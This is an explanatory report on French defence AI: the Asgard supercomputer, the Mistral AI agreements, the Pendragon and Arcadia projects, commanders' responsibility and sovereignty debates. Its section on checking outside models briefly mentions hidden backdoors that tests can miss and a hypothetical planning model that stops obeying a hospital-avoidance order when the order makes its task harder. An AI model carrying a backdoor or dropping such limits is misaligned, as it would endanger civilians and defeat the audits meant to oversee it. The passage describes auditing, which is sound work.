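The choice of supplier was controversial before the ministry announced it. Theatrum Belli's *Audition du ministre des armées et des anciens combattants* (2024) records a hearing on 14 October at which a deputy asked Lecornu about reports that HPE and Orange were about to beat Atos, the French company that had built EXA1. The state was trying to buy Atos's strategic assets at the time. The deputy asked whether choosing a mostly American bid would damage French sovereignty.

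Choosing Atos would have given the ministry a French manufacturer, but probably not French chips. Its subsidiary Eviden built the extension of Jean Zay with Nvidia processors, according to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*, and Alice Recoque will use chips from AMD, another American company. EXA1 also runs on AMD processors, so France already relied on American chips for its nuclear weapons simulations.

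When deputies questioned him, Rondepierre said that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on GPUs and that "we are obliged" to buy them through the ministry's partners. This strongly implies that Asgard contains Nvidia chips, though he did not say so directly. He added that the economy ministry and the president's office were holding high-level discussions on the problem. If a French or European alternative appeared, the ministry would have to work out how to use it, because AI software is so closely tied to the hardware it runs on.

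The ministry's precautions mainly protect the data. Asgard stands on a French military site and has no internet connection, and cleared French staff maintain it. An American company or court would therefore find it very hard to extract anything from it. The precautions protect less against a flaw hidden in the chips or their built-in software before delivery, although such a flaw would be harder to exploit without an outside connection.

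Asgard depends on some parts that only American companies make. If relations with Washington deteriorate, it can keep running at least until it needs those parts. Replacing the whole machine would be harder, and Rondepierre expected it to be obsolete within a few years. He told deputies that the ministry needed to think about investment over the long term and was still drawing up a roadmap for its future computing capacity.

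When it awarded the contract, the ministry also promised an industrial plan for defence AI supercomputers. The plan could include research on new computer designs, a joint research chair and support for innovation. The DGA was to lead it, working with the CEA's military division, the foreign intelligence service, AMIAD and the joint network service. The ministry did not name AID as a participant, although the plan concerns innovation.

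The French government has since renationalised Bull, the supercomputer maker that had belonged to Atos. Kelly describes the LUMI-AI contract as Bull's first major deal since the renationalisation. The ministry could therefore buy Asgard's successor from a French state-owned company, but unless a European chipmaker catches up, Bull would still have to buy the AI processors abroad.

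## The Mistral AI agreements and the meaning of sovereign AI

Rondepierre calls AMIAD's three ways of working "faire" (building a system itself), "faire faire" (ordering it from a company) and "faire avec" (developing it with a partner). He told the Assemblée nationale that AMIAD does not compete with private companies and buys when a supplier offers the right quality, price and timing. The exceptions are uses reserved for the state, above all nuclear deterrence, the only one he named.

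None of the three conditions concerns the supplier's nationality, so an American company could in principle meet them all. The Ministère des Armées promised in *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* that AMIAD would keep deploying the best solutions while maintaining French sovereignty. Those aims conflict whenever the best solution is foreign. Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models, lets the ministry avoid choosing between them to some extent. Rondepierre told deputies that the company's French roots and international reputation made it of critical interest.

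### The two Mistral agreements

Rondepierre described the relationship as an exchange in which AMIAD gets Mistral's know-how and Mistral can tell other customers that the armed forces use its products. Mistral also gains experience with unusual data, such as satellite and hyperspectral images. (Hyperspectral cameras record many more wavelengths than ordinary ones, which can help distinguish camouflage netting from leaves.) He did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would distract it from its main business. Keeping that business going also benefits the ministry, since Mistral's civilian customers help pay for the models.

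On 4 March 2025, Rondepierre signed a memorandum with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist and cofounder, at the opening of AMIAD's research unit in Palaiseau. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025), it has two parts:

- Research on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and on robotics, automation and embedded models.
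- The industrialisation of certain products for French defence, meaning the work of turning a prototype into software that the forces can use at scale.

The ministry called this a "future partnership", so the memorandum was probably a statement of intent and not an order.

Nine months later, on 16 December 2025, the ministry notified Mistral of a framework agreement, which it announced on 8 January 2026. The agreement lasts three years, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so its announcement does not show how much the ministry has bought.

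The armed forces, all the ministry's directorates and services, and public bodies linked to the ministry may use the agreement. These bodies include the CEA, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service. AMIAD oversees the agreement, according to *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, a Reuters report carried by Inside Telecom.

The CEA, already a Mistral customer, announced in June 2026 that it had renewed its own agreement with the company for Maïa, an experimental generative AI platform for its 22,000 staff (CEA, 2026). It is unclear whether the CEA used the ministry's framework for the renewal.

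By October 2026 the ministry was using Mistral's AI to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run a robot unit called Pendragon, according to Thierry. These examples cover all three of AMIAD's fields: administration, operations and embedded AI. It is unclear which are still trials. Army Recognition gives a longer list of uses, including translating technical manuals and searching maintenance records, but inferred it from Mistral's range of products. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) repeats the memorandum's research themes without naming a product.

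### What the state gets

The ministry announced that the agreement covers Mistral's models, software and services. Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune its models on defence data.

The most important question is who controls the weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without contacting its developer. Running a model on a network cut off from the internet, like Asgard's, requires a local copy of the weights. The ministry therefore almost certainly holds the weights of some Mistral models, but it may not have the right to keep using them after the contract ends.

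| Item | What is public |
|---|---|
| Models, software and services | Included |
| Use on French infrastructure | Promised by Mistral |
| Fine-tuning on defence data | Promised by Mistral |
| Model weights | Local copies very likely, long-term rights unclear |
| Ownership of fine-tuned models | Unclear |
| Technical support | Probably among the services, terms unclear |
| Price | Undisclosed |

If AMIAD and Mistral fine-tuned a model on secret sonar recordings, the resulting model would probably be secret too, so the company could not take it away. But if Mistral owned the underlying model and the licence expired, the navy might no longer be able to legally use or update it. Mistral has released some of its models under open licences, which would avoid this problem, but it is unclear whether the ministry mainly uses those or the company's commercial models.

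### Pendragon and Arcadia

When he opened the research unit in March 2025, Lecornu also launched an AMIAD-led project to develop autonomous robots that work as a pack. The Ministère des Armées did not name the project, but it appears to be Pendragon. Robots in a pack have to share what they detect and divide up the work, ideally without a person steering each one. Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical deputy director, discussed Pendragon with Thierry in October 2026. It is unclear how close Pendragon is to being operational.

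More is known about Arcadia, a command system that France is developing as an alternative to Maven, from the American company Palantir. Maven combines drone footage, satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. According to Defence Matters, it looks for patterns and possible targets so that commanders can act faster. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025.

The French army tested Arcadia during the exercises Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, according to *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a summary from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF). General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, called Arcadia "our response to Maven". Euronews (2026) reported that a trial with allies was due at a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. The military showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September, but it will not enter service before the end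 of 2027, according to Lausson's *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (2026).

Companies were still competing for the contracts in October. Thales, the French defence electronics group, had built a candidate system in five months and planned to bid on every layer, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). La Lettre describes Arcadia as the general staff's platform, which suggests that the defence staff leads the project. Droniou also discussed Arcadia, so AMIAD probably has a technical role, though it is unclear what.

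Mistral's AI helps to run Pendragon, and the company is one of the suppliers behind Arcadia, along with Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI (formerly Preligens, whose software was meant for Artemis.IA). Using one French company for office work, robots and command software is convenient, but a failure or change of owner at Mistral could disrupt all three at once.

### Checking outside models

Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that AMIAD audits outside tools for security and alignment, to know precisely what is in them. A security audit looks for ways to break into a system, steal its data or trigger hidden behaviour. An alignment audit checks whether a model does what its users intend. For example, auditors might tell a planning model to keep strikes away from a hospital, then see whether it still obeys when doing so makes its task harder.

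"Precisely" is too strong a word. Engineers can't read a model's weights as they read ordinary computer code, so they rely heavily on tests, and these can miss a well-hidden backdoor. It is also unclear which tests AMIAD uses and what result would lead it to reject a model.

Audits are more useful when AMIAD has the model's weights. It can test the model on secret scenarios as often as it likes and make sure that the forces use the version it tested. If a model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can see the tests and may change the model afterwards.

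### Keeping commanders responsible

AMIAD works with the ministry's ethics committee and provides technical advice, but it does not write the ministry's ethical rules for AI. Rondepierre told deputies that commanders remain responsible for autonomous systems, and that AMIAD has to give them the technical means to exercise that responsibility. He said he would have failed in his mission if it did not.

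He described two ways to do this. A commander can approve each decision to fire, as long as there is a working link to the weapon. Where jamming has cut the link, the commander must have given the machine a clear order in advance. The order sets out the conditions under which the machine may fire, where and how it may be used, and how it should behave.

A commander who gives an order in advance is responsible for its limits but does not see the particular target. An order might allow a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley for an hour. If an ambulance convoy then enters the valley, the result depends on how well the drone can tell the vehicles apart and on whether the order covered such a case. Rondepierre said the engineers who build a system know its effects exactly and can explain them. This is hard to guarantee for software that learns from examples, particularly in conditions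 the engineers did not test.

Approval by a person can also become a formality. The deputy Catherine Hervieu cited reports that Israeli operators had looked only very briefly at AI-suggested targets before ordering strikes. Rondepierre declined to comment on international news. He accepted that people could no longer keep up if the time from observation to action shrank towards zero, but said designers and users could choose to avoid this.

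He saw no need for a new kind of legal review for weapons with AI. He thought the existing reviews still worked, but that the ministry would need different evidence to pass them. He promised deputies that he could show them how AMIAD had applied the ethical principles to any system. That would be a stronger safeguard than a general assurance if parliament asked for the evidence and secrecy rules allowed AMIAD to provide it.

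### Easier purchases and more open weapons

On 19 June 2026, Catherine Vautrin designated defence AI an essential security interest, which she said put it on the same level as deterrence, intelligence or cryptography. According to the communiqué, republished in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) by AASSDN, an association of former intelligence personnel, the ministry wanted the change because ordinary public purchasing often struggles to combine speed, the latest technology and trusted suppliers.

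The ministry did not name the legal basis, but it is probably Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article allows a member state to take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production or trade of arms. France could use it to negotiate directly with a supplier it trusts, without an open competition. But European courts expect a government to show that the exception is necessary for each purchase.

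The Mistral framework came six months earlier, so it did not depend on the designation. Future orders for weapons or targeting software might use the faster procedures.

In the communiqué, the ministry also makes its clearest recent statement on sovereignty, saying that it must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and must "control the dependencies to which it consents". It therefore accepts that some dependence will remain.

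French suppliers can create dependence too. If a manufacturer keeps the interfaces of a combat aircraft's software secret, only that manufacturer can add a new AI function, and it can set the price. The DGA, headed by Patrick Pailloux, is trying to prevent this by requiring open designs in its contracts, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). Open interfaces would make it easier to replace a component, whoever supplied it. They also need protection, since each connection gives an attacker another possible way in.

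### The allied centre at Rennes

On 12 November 2026 the ministry announced the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), the allied centre due to open in Rennes in summer 2027. According to Le Monde Informatique, ICAID will work on common methods for evaluating military AI, so that one country's forces can judge whether to rely on another's systems. It will not build AI services for the armed forces, which remains AMIAD's job for France.

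NATO has frozen the creation of new centres of excellence, so France is going ahead with the centre without NATO accreditation, which it hopes to get later. Six allies have shown interest, though none had officially committed by mid-November. The centre is to have at least 34 staff, 17 of them French. The ministry invited 22 countries to a conference on 19 and 20 November to discuss how to run it, and participants are due to formalise their commitments in March 2027.

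Common tests would be useful even for countries that buy different systems. But allies may wonder whether the test methods will favour French products, with French staff filling up to half the posts at a site close to AMIAD's.

### Three views of sovereignty

Some politicians want full national control. At Rondepierre's hearing, Frank Giletti of the far-right Rassemblement national said that any European cooperation must protect French interests and industrial independence. Deputies of the left-wing La France insoumise proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale for France to develop its own data-processing software and stop depending on foreign products. Full control would prevent any foreign government from cutting France off, but the ministry would have to replace the American processors in its computers as well as the software.

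Rondepierre takes a more modest view. In his interview with the Ministère des Armées, he said France could not realistically produce everything itself. He said it should start by mastering existing technologies, so that it could do the work itself if it lost access to some of them. He gave deputies the example of AI models that are no longer available as open source.

A model that AMIAD has already downloaded would keep working after such a cut-off. France would not get later versions, so its copy would gradually become outdated. AMIAD could adapt the old model to new tasks, but training a large replacement would take far more computing power. Rondepierre's approach is therefore convincing for running and adapting models, but less so for replacing them. France would probably need Mistral for that, which makes the undisclosed terms of the framework agreement more important.

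European cooperation could spread the cost and widen the choice of suppliers. Rondepierre expected defence AI to need a European dimension, at least in industry, and called the ability to work with allies' systems an unavoidable constraint. In July 2026 Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to examine a shared "European sovereign digital backbone". TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* reported that their declaration named Arcadia alongside "comparable German solutions".

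German officials nevertheless worry that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones, according to internal government notes obtained by Politico and described in TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. Germany is building its own data platform. The European Commission set aside €3.3 million for Arcadia but then decided that it did not qualify as a project of common interest. The projects that won funding each involve about ten companies from several countries, and Arcadia was too purely French for now, according to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026). France can apply again.

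The German objection is fair because, by Rondepierre's own standard, a German general should be able to keep Arcadia running if France withdrew its support. France could meet that standard by sharing the code and the weights, or by letting German companies supply some of the parts, but it would then have less control.

### The dependence on American software

Critics say France is still far from independent. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* describes technological dependence on the United States as a central issue for the armed forces' freedom of action, as data, software, cloud services and AI become more important in war. The deputies of La France insoumise pointed to the use of two Palantir products, Maven through NATO and Gotham at the DGSI, the domestic intelligence service.

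The DGSI belongs to the interior ministry, so its use of Gotham is not evidence about the armed forces. In June 2026, six months after renewing its contract with Palantir, the service announced that it would switch to software from the French company ChapsVision. Maven is the more serious problem for the armed forces. A senior NATO commander told Politico that Maven had no real European alternative, and Justel acknowledged that NATO's use of it raised questions of digital sovereignty.

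The ministry's main answer to this criticism is Arcadia. Vautrin told the Senate in June 2026 that she fully supported it, and that it would meet NATO standards and work with allied systems. The chief of the defence staff made a broader case in October, saying that France could not leave the mastery of data to China or the United States, as Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reported. Arcadia answers the criticism in principle, but it will not be in service before the end of 2027. Even then, France can choose the software only for its own headquarters, and French officers serving in NATO headquarters will still have to use Maven for as long as the alliance keeps it.
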